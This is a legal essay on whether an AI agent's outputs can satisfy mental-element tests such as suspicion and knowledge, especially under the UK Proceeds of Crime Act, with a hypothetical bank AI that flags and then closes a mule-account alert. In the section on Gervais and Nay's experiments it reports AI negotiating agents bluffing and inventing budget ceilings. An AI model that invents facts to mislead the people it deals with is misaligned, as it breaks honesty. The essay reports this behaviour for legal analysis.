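# Suspicion, Knowledge and Reasonable Inquiry in Law When an AI Agent Does the Perceiving

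## Legal duties that depend on a state of mind

Many legal duties begin only when somebody is in a particular state of mind. An employee of a British bank who suspects that a customer is laundering money must report it. A person who dishonestly receives stolen goods commits an offence only if he knows or believes they are stolen. Lawyers call the state of mind that a claim, offence or duty requires its mental element. Other duties depend on checking. A lawyer may have to make reasonable inquiry into the contents of a court document before signing it. Reasonable inquiry means whatever checking the law requires before a person signs, certifies or relies on something.

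Legislators and judges made these rules with human beings in mind, and companies that learn things through them. Companies now hand much of the reading and watching to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human input. An AI agent may therefore be the only thing that took in the facts on which a duty depends. The agent cannot owe the duty, and the people who could owe it did not see those facts. What happens to the duty then depends partly on how we understand the machines and partly on why legislators used words like "suspects".

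### Why the law looks at minds

One reason the law considers a person's state of mind is to assign blame fairly. In *Sweet v Parsley*, the House of Lords cleared a teacher who had been convicted of a drugs offence because tenants smoked cannabis, without her knowledge, in a farmhouse she had let to them. The judges presumed that every offence requires a guilty mind unless there is reason to think Parliament intended otherwise. Lord Diplock's version of the presumption protects anyone who believes, honestly and on reasonable grounds, in facts that would make the act innocent.

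The other reason, which has less to do with guilt, is that a duty to report is useless unless it falls on someone who has something to report. The legislature therefore needs a trigger that identifies whoever holds the information, and does so early. Lord Devlin, in a passage that English and Australian judges have since quoted, placed suspicion "at or near the starting point of an investigation", with provisional proof at its end. If people had to report only what they knew, the police would often hear about it after the money had gone.

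With human beings, the two reasons rarely lead to different results, because the employee who has the information can also fairly be blamed for not reporting it. With an AI agent, the company's own systems may contain the information early enough to be useful to the police, even though no individual deserves blame. How far someone is willing to extend words like "suspicion" and "knowledge" to a machine will depend a good deal on whether they think a given duty is about guilt or about getting information to the authorities.

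### From suspicion to knowledge

Suspicion, belief and knowledge are ordered by how firmly a person holds that something is so, from suspicion at the weakest to knowledge at the strongest. Everyday usage blurs the distinctions between them. Lord Scott warned that "suspicion" alone can describe anything from vague unease to firm belief, so courts have had to set a minimum for what counts as suspicion.

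In England, the Court of Appeal set a low threshold for suspicion in *Regina v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva* (2006). For the money-laundering offence in that case, a person suspects if she thinks there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. Unease is not enough, but she does not need firm or specific grounds. The High Court of Australia in *George v Rockett* (1990) relied on an older formula, under which suspicion is more than idle wondering and amounts to "a positive feeling of actual apprehension or mistrust". The English wording describes a judgment about what is possible, while the Australian wording is closer to describing an emotion. The difference hardly matters while only human beings do the suspecting, but it could matter a lot for software, which can more plausibly estimate a possibility than feel mistrust.

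Belief is a stronger state of mind than suspicion, which is only the thought that something may be so. The Australian judges described belief as an inclination of the mind towards accepting a proposition rather than rejecting it. Belief can still leave something to surmise, and the grounds for it need not show that the proposition is more likely true than not.

*George v Rockett* also shows that the difference between suspicion and belief can decide whether a warrant is valid. A detective in Queensland wanted a warrant to search a solicitor's office for papers in the handwriting of a former police commissioner, who was facing perjury charges. The statute required reasonable grounds for suspecting that the papers were in the office, and reasonable grounds for believing that they would provide evidence of an offence. Nobody disputed that the detective's sworn complaint met the requirement of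 suspicion, but it supported the requirement of belief only with his assertion that he had grounds, so the court held the warrant invalid.

The judges also gave the example of a fatal shooting with a revolver, in which a witness has seen the probable killer burying an object wrapped in cloth in his backyard. If the police ask to search for "an object wrapped in cloth", they have excellent grounds for suspecting that it is there, but much weaker grounds for believing that any such object will be evidence. If they ask to search for a revolver, they have weaker grounds for suspecting that it is there, but excellent grounds for believing that it will be evidence, even though the witness saw the same thing. A person suspects or believes a particular proposition, so changing the proposition can change whether the grounds are sufficient. It will often be unclear which proposition, if any, an AI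 agent's output supports.

Knowledge is a stricter standard than suspicion or belief, because a person can suspect or believe something false but cannot know it. Gledhill criticises New Zealand judges for accepting belief where a criminal statute requires knowledge. He argues that legislators plainly know the difference between knowledge, belief and suspicion, since they use all three words, and that courts should apply the one they chose. A court that would not accept a person's belief as knowledge has no obvious reason to accept an AI agent's confident output as knowledge.

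### Inquiry is conduct

Inquiry is something a person does, rather than a state of mind like suspicion or knowledge. The High Court of Australia had to separate inquiry from suspicion when it considered the role of the magistrate who issued the warrant. An earlier Queensland decision had required a magistrate to share the police officer's suspicion, which the High Court called excessive. The magistrate had to examine the grounds and be satisfied that they would lead a reasonable person to suspect, but did not personally have to suspect anything. The examination had to be real, and the court approved an earlier judge's complaint about magistrates who scan the correct formal phrases, "perceived but not considered", and then sign.

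So a person can inquire properly and still suspect nothing, or suspect strongly without having checked anything. The threshold for inquiry can also be lower than the threshold for suspicion, since the Australian judges accepted that a reason to suspect a fact is more than a reason to look into it. This separation is convenient for AI agents, because it is much easier to accept that software checked a set of records than that it mistrusted a customer. Whether its checking satisfies a duty that the law places on a person is a separate question.

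### What the person thought, and what a reasonable person would have thought

A court can apply these words in two main ways. Under a subjective test, it asks what the person actually thought. In one English case (report republished by Thomson Reuters, 2024), a man had received a stolen electric kettle through an odd arrangement for collecting and delivering it, and the Lord Chief Justice said that the whole case "reeked with suspicion". The magistrates had found that the man ought to have known it was stolen. The Lord Chief Justice held that they had used the wrong test if they meant that any reasonable man would have realised this, because they had to decide what this man knew or believed.

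If Parliament had instead made it an offence to receive a kettle with reasonable cause to suspect that it was stolen, the man's trusting nature would not help him. The test would be objective, based on what a reasonable person would have thought or done with the same information. Parliament has made this kind of change for arrangements that fund terrorism, replacing "knows or suspects" with "knows or has reasonable cause to suspect". In *Regina v Lane and Another* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that the only possible purpose of the change was to remove the need to prove actual suspicion. The court also held that this did not create an offence of strict liability, where the accused's fault is irrelevant, because there must still be a cause for suspicion.

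A mixed test takes the facts as the person believed them to be and then judges the conduct by an outside standard. English courts use this kind of test for dishonesty. In its summary of *Ivey v Genting* (2017), the UK Supreme Court told judges and juries to establish the person's actual knowledge or belief first, and then to apply the standards of ordinary decent people, whether or not the person recognised those standards. HSF Kramer's *UK Supreme Court considers test for dishonesty in criminal cases* (2017) recounts the judges' example of a visitor from a country with free public transport who takes a bus without paying on his first day in England. He is not dishonest, because ordinary people would see nothing dishonest in failing to pay for a bus he believed was free.

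Judges will not slide from one test to another to be helpful. Da Silva's lawyer asked the Court of Appeal to read "suspecting" as "reasonably suspecting", and the judges called the argument impossible, since Parliament had written "reasonable grounds" elsewhere in the same Act and left it out here. They noted that the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the main British money-laundering statute, also uses both phrases. (They doubted that the difference would often hurt a defendant, because a jury is unlikely to find that someone suspected a thing with no reason to suspect it.)

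Much of the difficulty with AI agents depends on whether the legal test is subjective or objective. A subjective test requires that an actual state of mind exist somewhere. Under an objective test, a court asks only what a reasonable person would have concluded from a given body of information, so the argument is about whether that information includes what only the software took in.

### Persons, principals and two kinds of agent

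These duties assume someone who can have a duty. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, defines legal personhood as the capacity to bear rights and duties within a legal system. Humans and companies both have it. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes personhood as a bundle that commonly includes owning property, making contracts, and suing and being sued. The bundle need not be the same for every legal person, and legal systems have given some form of personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

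The word "agent" is confusing here because it has two meanings. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another, the principal, with authority to change the principal's legal position, such as an estate agent who signs a contract for a seller. Such an agent is ordinarily a legal person with duties of its own. An AI agent is a piece of technology, such as the Law Commission's example of a system that someone tells to plan a holiday, which then chooses the destination, finds a hotel and books the flights. The person or company it acts for is still a principal in the ordinary sense, but it does not follow that the software is an agent in the legal sense.

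English lawyers now treat it as settled that AI has no legal personality and can neither owe duties nor incur liability. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), this was the conclusion of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that sets out how English law applies to new technology. The Taskforce published its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), in July 2026. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that an employer can be vicariously liable (liable for another's wrong without personal fault) when a member of staff misuses an AI system. Nobody can be vicariously liable for the system itself, because it cannot commit a wrong.

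Several American states have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or passed such measures. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced, excludes AI systems from the definition of "person" and declares them nonsentient. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* points out that these laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no rights or responsibilities, and that their main effect is to stop judges from deciding otherwise. Some of the laws' sponsors worry that companies will shift blame onto software. Duties that depend on a state of mind raise a different worry, which is that a company won't need to blame the software if it can truthfully say that none of its people knew.

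The Law Commission illustrates this difficulty with a false-statement offence, where what matters is whether the relevant person had the required knowledge, and the AI system's own "knowledge" is irrelevant. A company has no mind of its own either, but courts have long treated it as knowing things by attribution, counting the state of mind of certain human beings as the company's. So even though an AI system cannot owe a duty, it remains an open question whether what it detected can count towards the state of mind of a person or company that can owe one.

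### A bank's AI agent at two in the morning

In a hypothetical case, a bank's AI agent reviews an alert at 02:00. An alert is an automated signal that a customer or transaction matches a pattern worth examining. This customer has received many small transfers and sent the total abroad. The agent writes a note that the pattern fits a mule account, which is an account that someone lends to criminals for moving money, and then closes the alert. No employee reads the note. The money later proves to be the proceeds of crime.

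Whether the bank has broken a duty depends on four questions.

1. What did the agent perceive? "Perceive" need mean no more than that the software took in the transfers and produced an output about them. Even so, the note is ambiguous. "Fits a mule account" could mean that this probably is one, that it might be, or that it resembles one in ways the agent then discounted.
2. Does that count as the state the law requires? A human reviewer who wrote the same words might well have suspected something. It is harder to say whether the words show suspicion when software generated them.
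3. Whose state is it? The agent can owe no duty, so its output matters only if the law connects it to the bank or to one of the bank's employees.
4. What duty follows? The bank might have to report the customer, or investigate further, or do nothing, and each possible duty has its own mental element and its own test.

The legal questions are whether the bank suspected its customer at 02:00, whether it knew anything about the money, and, if the law required it to look into the account, whether it had done so when the agent closed the alert.

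## Whether a machine's internal state can count as knowledge or suspicion

If a human reviewer had written that an account fitted the pattern of a mule account and then closed the alert, a court would want to know what she was thinking. The Law Commission would not ask that about the bank's software. In its example of the false-statement offence, a company's AI system writes to investors without human review and learns that false statements persuade more people to sign. The Commission thinks it may be hard to show that the company actually knew of any false statement, because none of its employees did.

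This is plainly right as an account of who can commit the offence, but it leaves open whether anything in the system counts as knowledge. That question matters to anyone who wants to attribute the system's knowledge to its user. If the system only stores data, the company is like someone with an unopened letter on the desk, whereas if the system can know things, the company is more like someone whose secretary has read the letter.

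### When stored information becomes knowledge

Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, tried to say when an artificial agent knows something and when its principal should count as knowing it too. On the definition that Chopra and White gave in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, their later book, an artificial agent knows a proposition when all four of these conditions hold, and only then:

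1. The proposition is true.
2. The agent can readily get at the information that the proposition contains.
3. The agent can put that information to work in doing its job.
4. The information reached the agent by a reliable cognitive process, and not by accident.

The definition comes from everyday speech. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, borrows an example from the philosopher Andy Clark. A passer-by asks whether you know the time, and you say yes while reaching for your phone. You didn't have the time in your head, but you could get it at once and use it. Chopra then applies the conditions to the statement that Amazon knows his shipping address. The address is correct, and the website's software can find it without a huge computation and use it to send him books. The code that took the address from a form also saved it properly;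 if the address had ended up in the database by chance, Amazon would not know it.

A bank's transaction database, together with the software that uses it, does well on this test, at least for single entries. The system knows that a customer received £400 on Tuesday. It is much less clear that it knows what follows from its entries. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a work on how to model the beliefs of artificial agents, imagines two programs that both know the rules of chess. Whether White can force a win follows from the rules, so the programs conclude that they must already know the answer and have no reason to play. The conclusion is absurd, because no foreseeable computer could search every possible game. Likewise, a bank's records may contain everything needed to expose a laundering network without the bank's system knowing that the network exists.

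The second condition deals with this by requiring ready access, but Chopra accepts that access is a matter of degree, both physically and computationally. What a system knows therefore depends partly on the price of computing. A search across ten million accounts that was impractical a decade ago may now be routine, so on this definition the bank's system could come to know more about its customers without receiving any new facts.

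A language model is harder to assess than a database because its information can come from its training or from documents it is given. The bank's agent was given records of the transfers. The transfers were real, the agent could use the records in its review, and it presumably received them through software that works. It therefore knew, in Chopra and White's sense, that the account had taken in many small sums and sent the total abroad. The money turned out to be criminal, but the agent did not know this because it had only evidence for it.

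What a model learned in training meets the conditions less clearly. Ready access is doubtful if the model produces a fact when a question is worded one way but not when it is worded another. Reliability is also doubtful, because a model can give a correct answer and a lucky guess in equally confident wording. The Law Commission points out that AI systems routinely make up highly credible-looking information, and that lawyers have cited non-existent cases in court as a result.

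How strongly a model's answer indicates knowledge depends on how often the model guesses when it does not know. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 24 of the other 40, so 71% of its 84 answers are right. The second guesses wrongly on only 2 of them, so 97% of its 62 answers are right. An unhedged assertion from the second model is therefore much better evidence that it knows something. However, a guessing rate measured on factual questions might not carry over to an agent reading bank records.

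The third condition is the most open to manipulation. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent only to write marketing messages, and the agent reads an email in which a customer admits to a theft. The admission is of no use for marketing, so the agent arguably doesn't know about the theft. A company could then limit what its agent counts as knowing by giving it narrow tasks. Chopra and White's later paper, *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, uses a similar test for privacy. The test depends on what the agent is able and empowered to do with personal data, whether or not a human also reads it. That seems a sensible way to decide whether a machine has invaded someone's privacy, but it is less attractive where the law is meant to make companies notice things.

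### Adapting the conditions to suspicion

Chopra and White's definition of knowledge does not fit suspicion. Their first condition, that the fact be true, must be dropped because a person can suspect something false. The second must also change, because someone who suspects a fact has only grounds for it and some view of what they suggest. The nearest equivalent in software is probably a result that marks the suspected fact as a real possibility and can affect what the system does next, for instance by making it request documents or pass the case to a human.

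The agent's note might qualify as suspicion. But the agent then closed the alert, so either it considered the possibility raised in the note and discounted it, or the note did not influence the decision. The agent resembles a reviewer who had a suspicion and put it aside only in the first case.

The English threshold, a possibility that is more than fanciful, fits this definition fairly well. The Australian formula of apprehension or mistrust does not, unless a probability estimate counts as mistrust. Even the English threshold is hard to apply to software, because people suspect selectively. Most customers never cross a bank clerk's mind, whereas software can assign a probability to every customer every night. If a 2% chance is more than fanciful, the software would count as suspecting a great many of them. Somebody has to choose the probability at which suspicion begins, and that choice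 reflects the bank's or the legislature's purpose in using the word more than any fact about the machine.

Sartor, writing on software agents and the law, takes the same general approach as Chopra and White. He proposes to define cognitive states neutrally enough to cover some artificial entities as well as people. Lawyers could then keep one vocabulary for both, but a definition neutral enough for software may leave out whatever made the human state blameworthy.

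### Intent as a tool, and whether suspicion is one too

Gervais and Nay would say that a machine's internal state is the wrong thing to look for. In *The Phantom Agent*, they argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and that courts have never used it simply to report what was in somebody's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man said he had been joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. In American tort law, a person who was substantially certain that harm would follow can count as intending it, even if he did not want it.

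The philosopher John Searle objected that any meaning a computer's states have comes from its designers. Gervais and Nay reply that a company's intent also comes from others, and courts routinely rely on it. They find it more useful to ask whether treating a machine's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular legal rule.

They contrast this with what they call "metaphysical denial", and cite a 2024 essay by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks. The two pairs disagree less than that label suggests. Ayres and Balkin accept that the law can ascribe intent to something that has none, or can hold actors to a standard of reasonable behaviour. Neither pair thinks a court must find that the machine has a mind before holding anyone responsible for what it does.

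The argument carries over to suspicion only in part. Some of Gervais and Nay's examples concern how a state of mind is proved. They rightly point out that criminal courts infer intent from conduct and circumstances, but those courts still require the intent to exist. This point decided the case of the stolen kettle, where the magistrates could have inferred the man's belief from the odd arrangement but still had to find that he held it.

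Their contract examples don't transfer easily either. *Lucy v. Zehmer* protects a buyer who relied on appearances, but nobody relies on a bank appearing to suspect its customers. Gervais and Nay also say that when software makes a contract with no human watching, the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent. That decision can't supply suspicion in the same way, because a company can choose in advance to be bound by whatever its system agrees to, but it can't suspect in advance a customer who will open an account months later.

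The argument is stronger when it rests on purpose. If a duty exists to get information to the authorities, there is good reason to let a pattern detected by software trigger it. That reasoning helps little if the rule exists to punish a person for staying silent, and Gervais and Nay do not claim otherwise. They say courts should resist attributing criminal intent to an AI system, because punishment presupposes someone we can meaningfully blame. Even a duty meant to supply information presents a difficulty if the legislature wrote "suspects", because the word has a settled subjective meaning that English judges have already refused to rewrite.

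### Two experiments on purposeful behaviour

Gervais and Nay also tested whether AI agents behave in the ways from which courts infer intent. In their first experiment, an agent had to build a working web server with user authentication while the environment kept breaking. Software components were missing, file permissions were wrong, network ports conflicted and a configuration file became corrupted midway. They ran the experiment 50 times, randomising the order and severity of the failures.

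In the 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. When a command failed, it rarely just repeated it. It usually changed its method, often referring to the earlier failure. Oddly, the success rate was highest when all four kinds of failure were active at once, apparently because small repairs had become impossible and the agent started again with a new design. In some of the trials counted as giving up, the agent still produced complete code, but the code could not run in the damaged environment.

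The second experiment consisted of 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence. One agent had instructions to keep the cost low and the terms flexible, and to obtain the source code. The other had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a template or a negotiating strategy. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and the agents produced terms that were not in their instructions. They also bluffed, opening with extreme demands and inventing budget ceilings.

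Gervais and Nay say that they used controlled settings and that their results do not represent all AI systems or establish consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation, with minimal human steering. It is easy to accept that the agents pursued goals flexibly, but less clear how much this adds to the case for intent. A chess program also sticks to its goal and changes its plans when an opponent blocks them, and few people would want a court to infer intent from that.

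The results matter even less for suspicion, because an observer can watch someone keep trying to get what they want, but a person who suspects something may do nothing visible. A comparable test would give an agent records containing hidden signs of crime and see whether it looked further, treated the customer differently or alerted a human without being told to. The bluffing is more relevant. When an agent announces a budget ceiling it doesn't have, its statement misrepresents its own information, and anyone who treats an agent's words as evidence of its internal state has to allow for that.

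### What ordinary people say a machine knows

Jurors decide what defendants knew, and legal terms such as "knows" start from ordinary usage, so it matters whether ordinary people apply them to machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people in the United States a short story about a farming company, in which Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Different versions of the story varied whether Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether anybody fell ill.

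Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Jarvis knew. What the story said about Jarvis's knowledge had a very large effect on the ratings, with a partial eta squared of 0.574. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation that a factor explains, excluding variation explained by the other factors. Stuart and Kneer treat anything below 0.06 as small. Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot made no significant difference overall.

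Stuart and Kneer tested whether people were speaking loosely when they said the robot knew. They showed participants four descriptions together: Jarvis knew, "knew" in quotation marks, had information, or was aware. If people had been speaking loosely, they should have preferred the weaker descriptions for the robot. They did not, and the relevant effect was tiny (0.004) and not significant.

That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the story explicitly told participants that Jarvis knew. Their agreement shows that people accept the word "knew" when someone else applies it to a robot, but not that they would choose it themselves after looking at a log file.

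The ratings also changed with the outcome, which has nothing to do with the robot's state. When the robot knew about the pollution, participants ascribed less knowledge to it than to the human if people fell ill, but there was little difference if nobody did. They also blamed the robot less when harm followed than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people faced with real victims look for a human who is responsible. If they are right, lay people who ascribe knowledge to a machine are already judging, in part, who ought to answer for the harm. Gervais and Nay say roughly the same about legal intent.

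A second experiment is closer to suspicion because it concerned awareness of a risk. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, told 347 participants that the robot was aware of a 20% chance of pollution and used the fertiliser anyway. The simplest robot had concepts such as potato and dollar but not pollution or human health. A more advanced one had those two as well, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people think and feel. The most advanced also had something like emotions.

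The robot's abilities had a strong effect (0.347) on whether participants agreed that it knew it was putting people's health at risk, and a smaller effect (0.131) on blame. The researchers used the knowledge question to measure recklessness. The simplest robot scored well below the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Kneer and Stuart conclude that the threshold is an understanding of human minds. Their design can't really establish this, because the middle robot gained new concepts and the ability to converse at the same time. A robot that is aware of a risk of pollution but has no concept of pollution is also hard to picture, and participants may have disbelieved that part of the story. Still, they did not accept that a machine knew of a danger merely because the story said it was aware of a probability; they also wanted it to understand what the probability was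 about.

When the robot was more advanced, participants were less inclined to say that the company that owned it had known of the risk (0.036) or had acted wrongly (0.071). They also blamed the company less, but that difference narrowly missed significance. These effects are modest, but they give reason to doubt that talk of machine knowledge will make companies more accountable.

Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and their participants had to imagine the machine. More recently, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. They measured fault rather than knowledge, and 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again.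 Participants shifted some of the AI's share to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

### Evidence of what a machine had registered

If a court did want to know what state the bank's agent was in at 02:00, the obvious place to start would be the agent's note. Courts are used to contemporaneous documents, but a model's wording depends heavily on its instructions. If the bank had told the agent to name the closest known crime pattern for every alert, "fits a mule account" would mean only that this was the closest pattern available.

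If the agent had written "30% likely to be a mule account", the figure alone would not settle whether the possibility was more than fanciful. It means 30% only if someone has checked that about three in ten of the accounts given that figure turn out to be mule accounts. A bank may find this hard to check, because it often never learns whether a customer it worried about was a criminal.

Logs are better evidence of what the agent took in. They can show which records it opened, when, and what it did next, which helps establish whether it had access to a fact and used it. Gervais and Nay used such logs to show that their agent changed its methods in response to failures. Agents also often write out their reasoning as they work, but this is an imperfect record of how they reached their answers.

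Researchers can also look inside a model. Gervais and Nay cite studies suggesting that some advanced systems build internal representations of features of the outside world, including one study on how language models represent space and time. But the Law Commission reports general agreement that these models lack the kind of conceptual model of the world that people have, and stresses that even experts find it hard to say why a model produces a given output. Both can be right, since a model might encode where a city is without understanding cities as a resident does. If investigators could show that the agent had internally represented this customer as a probable criminal, that would be the closest thing to direct evidence of a machine's suspicion. They would still have to show that the representation influenced what the agent did, since a model might encode information without using it.

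Asking the agent the next morning whether it had suspected the customer would not help much, because its answer would be a new output prompted by a leading question. Stuart and Kneer mention that philosophers distinguish a belief someone is consciously entertaining from one the person is merely disposed to hold. Nobody asked the agent at 02:00, and a model that says "yes, this could be laundering" whenever anyone asks has at most the second kind of belief.

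Rerunning the agent on the same transfers would be more informative, if the bank had kept the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same records. If the agent wrote "fits a mule account" in 97 runs out of 100, and stopped writing it when the engineers removed the foreign payments, the original note was very probably a response to what the customer had done. If it wrote those words in only 12 runs out of 100, or just as often about ordinary salary accounts, it would be hard to argue that the agent had suspected anything.

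## What suspicion means in money-laundering law and who must hold it

Even good evidence that the bank's agent suspected something would not show that anybody had a duty to report it. In the United Kingdom, that duty falls on people who work in regulated businesses, which include banks and accountancy firms. Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, such a person commits an offence if all four of these conditions hold:

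1. The person knows or suspects that somebody else is engaged in money laundering, or has reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting it.
2. The information behind the knowledge, suspicion or grounds came to the person in the course of regulated business.
3. The person can identify the launderer or locate the laundered property, or believes (or ought to believe) that the information may help to do so.
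4. The person does not report as soon as practicable after the information arrives.

A prosecutor can therefore rely on knowledge, suspicion or reasonable grounds for either. Only the reasonable grounds test is objective, so an employee can commit the offence without suspecting the customer. The government's *Commentary on Sections* for the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 calls it a negligence test. Employees who neither knew nor suspected have a defence if their employer never gave them the training that the government specifies. Anyone with a reasonable excuse for not reporting also has a defence.

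The maximum sentence is five years in prison. According to Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase in prosecutions* (2021), prosecutors had seldom brought the charge, but new guidance let them bring it even without enough evidence that anyone had planned or carried out laundering.

Most employees report internally to the firm's nominated officer, who decides whether to send a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the National Crime Agency. The officer has a separate duty under section 331 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. The same three alternatives apply, so the officer must report to the Agency if the internal report gives them knowledge, suspicion, or reasonable grounds for either. The government describes the officer as a filter, so the officer has to form a view of each case rather than forward every report.

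### Suspicions that people dismiss

In *Da Silva*, the Court of Appeal set the English threshold for suspicion at a more than fanciful possibility. The owner of coffee bars managed by Hilda Da Silva's husband had paid the wages of three "ghost workers" into Hilda Da Silva's bank accounts. The trial judge told the jury that any "inkling or fleeting thought" that the money might be criminal was enough to convict her. The Court of Appeal thought those words liable to mislead, but upheld the conviction.

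The judges also considered someone who suspects, thinks again and honestly dismisses the suspicion, perhaps because other evidence outweighs it. They accepted that a trial judge might then need to tell the jury that a suspicion must be settled, but only if there was some reason to think the defendant had actually done this.

The bank's agent may have dismissed a suspicion in this way when it closed the alert. A human reviewer who closed it because she decided the customer was collecting money for relatives abroad might have had no settled suspicion, and an agent's log might contain the same reasoning. But the judges meant an honest dismissal, and it is hard to say what would make software's dismissal honest or dishonest. A court could more easily decide whether the reason in the log was related to the records.

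### What HSBC had to prove

In September 2006 Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, asked HSBC's private bank in London to return about $28 million to the bank in Geneva that had sent it two months earlier. HSBC held the payment while it reported its suspicion and waited for the authorities to consent. It told Shah only that it was complying with its statutory obligations. It then delayed three more payments, including about $7,000 that Shah owed to a former employee, who went to the Zimbabwean police. Shah said the authorities there seized his investments as a result, and he sued HSBC for more than $300 million. By the trial, both sides accepted that the money in his accounts was not the proceeds of crime.

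HSBC's defence was that it had suspected otherwise at the time. Shah argued that a suspicion generated automatically by a computer program would not count, because no human would have held it. In the High Court, in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2009), Mr Justice Hamblen thought this "may well be correct", but said that human decision-making would inevitably be part of the process. In the Court of Appeal, in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), Lord Justice Longmore said that the position might be "less clear in theory", but found it almost impossible to imagine a report with no human input. HSBC's solicitor had also given evidence that at least three employees had been suspicious of each transaction, so neither judge had to decide the point.

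The judges' remarks weakly favour requiring a human to hold the suspicion. They rest on an assumption about how banks work that was reasonable in 2010 but is much less safe now that software can review an account, draft a report and submit it. Shah wanted the software's suspicion not to count, so that HSBC would lose its defence, whereas a prosecutor in the mule-account case would want it to count, so that somebody had a duty. "Suspects" ought to mean the same thing in both cases. A bank that persuaded a court that its software's suspicion justified holding a customer's money would struggle to argue later that its software could not suspect anyone.

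The Court of Appeal agreed with Hamblen that Shah could not attack the suspicion as irrational or carelessly formed, since the law does not require reasonable grounds for it. But it sent the case to trial because HSBC had to prove that the suspicion existed. Clifford Chance's *Suspicious minds* (2011) describes a further appeal about documents, in which the court held that a bank must disclose enough to establish that it had the necessary suspicion when it made the report. Lord Justice Lewison added that if a bank makes its own case harder to prove, it must accept the consequences.

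In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), the High Court had to decide at trial whose suspicion counted as HSBC's. Mr Justice Supperstone chose the nominated officer, Michael Wigley, who had authority to decide whether to report and had exercised his own judgment. Wigley's office received about 10,000 internal reports a year and sent about 4,500 of them to the authorities. He gave evidence over six days and named seven factors behind his suspicion of Shah, including the size of the payment, its rapid return to the bank it had come from, and Shah's explanation for moving it, which Wigley had found implausible.

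Cross-examination weakened some of these factors. Shah's account manager had already checked his explanation with the Geneva bank, and Wigley accepted that he would not have had this reason for suspicion if he had spoken to her. But Wigley only needed to have honestly suspected that the money was criminal, and the judge had no doubt that he had.

So HSBC still suspected, even though information held elsewhere in the bank would have weakened Wigley's suspicion. By the same reasoning, information in a system that a nominated officer never looked at does not show that the officer suspected anything, even if seeing it would have made the officer suspicious.

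A nominated officer can still form a suspicion by reading what software has produced. Wigley gave some weight to the suspicion of a colleague who knew the customer, but treated the final decision as his own. An officer who reads an AI agent's note and thinks it may well be right also has a suspicion, even if the agent is unreliable. But if the officer approved hundreds of the agent's reports at once without opening them, perhaps no human being would have suspected anything, and a customer whose payment the bank had delayed could require the bank to prove that someone had.

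### The Law Commission's review

The Law Commission's *Anti-money laundering* (2019) criticises the suspicion threshold mainly for being low, unclear and inconsistently applied. The Commission also found that individual reporters, not their companies, bear the risk of prosecution, which encourages them to report defensively. Some said that fear of prosecution often overrode their rational judgment. The authorities received 634,113 suspicious activity reports between October 2015 and March 2017, many of little use to investigators.

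The Commission examined 563 reports in which somebody sought consent to go ahead with a transaction, as HSBC had done with Shah's payments. It concluded that 482 (85.6%) met the *Da Silva* test of suspicion, but only 295 (52.4%) showed reasonable grounds. In one case, a bank froze a customer's account over a payment of under £100 to an ordinary shop in Amsterdam. The reporter had worried that the customer might buy lawful items that a drug user could use.

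In another of the Commission's examples, an investigator reviewed an automated alert, found nothing suspicious and closed it. A second investigator then reported the customer without giving any identifiable reason beyond the alert. The Commission counted this report as failing the *Da Silva* test.

That conclusion seems premature, because the test is what the reporter thought, with or without good grounds, and the Commission was judging from the text of the reports. The second investigator may have trusted the alert system, honestly thought that laundering was possible and explained it badly. The finding that about 15% of the reports fell short is probably better evidence of poor explanation than of missing suspicion. It is also weak evidence about reports under section 330, because requests for consent made up only about 4% of all SARs in the period the Commission studied.

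The Commission recommended against defining suspicion in the Act. It thought legislators should define an ordinary English word only if they want to change its meaning. Of the 36 respondents on this point, 27 agreed that a definition would cause problems. The Commission recommended official guidance and a standard reporting form instead.

The Crown Prosecution Service had proposed a definition of suspicion based on an American case about police searches. It would require specific facts and inferences that someone could put into words and that indicated a possibility, and a person would have to realise that the possibility might be true. The Commission objected that this arguably brought in a standard of reasonableness.

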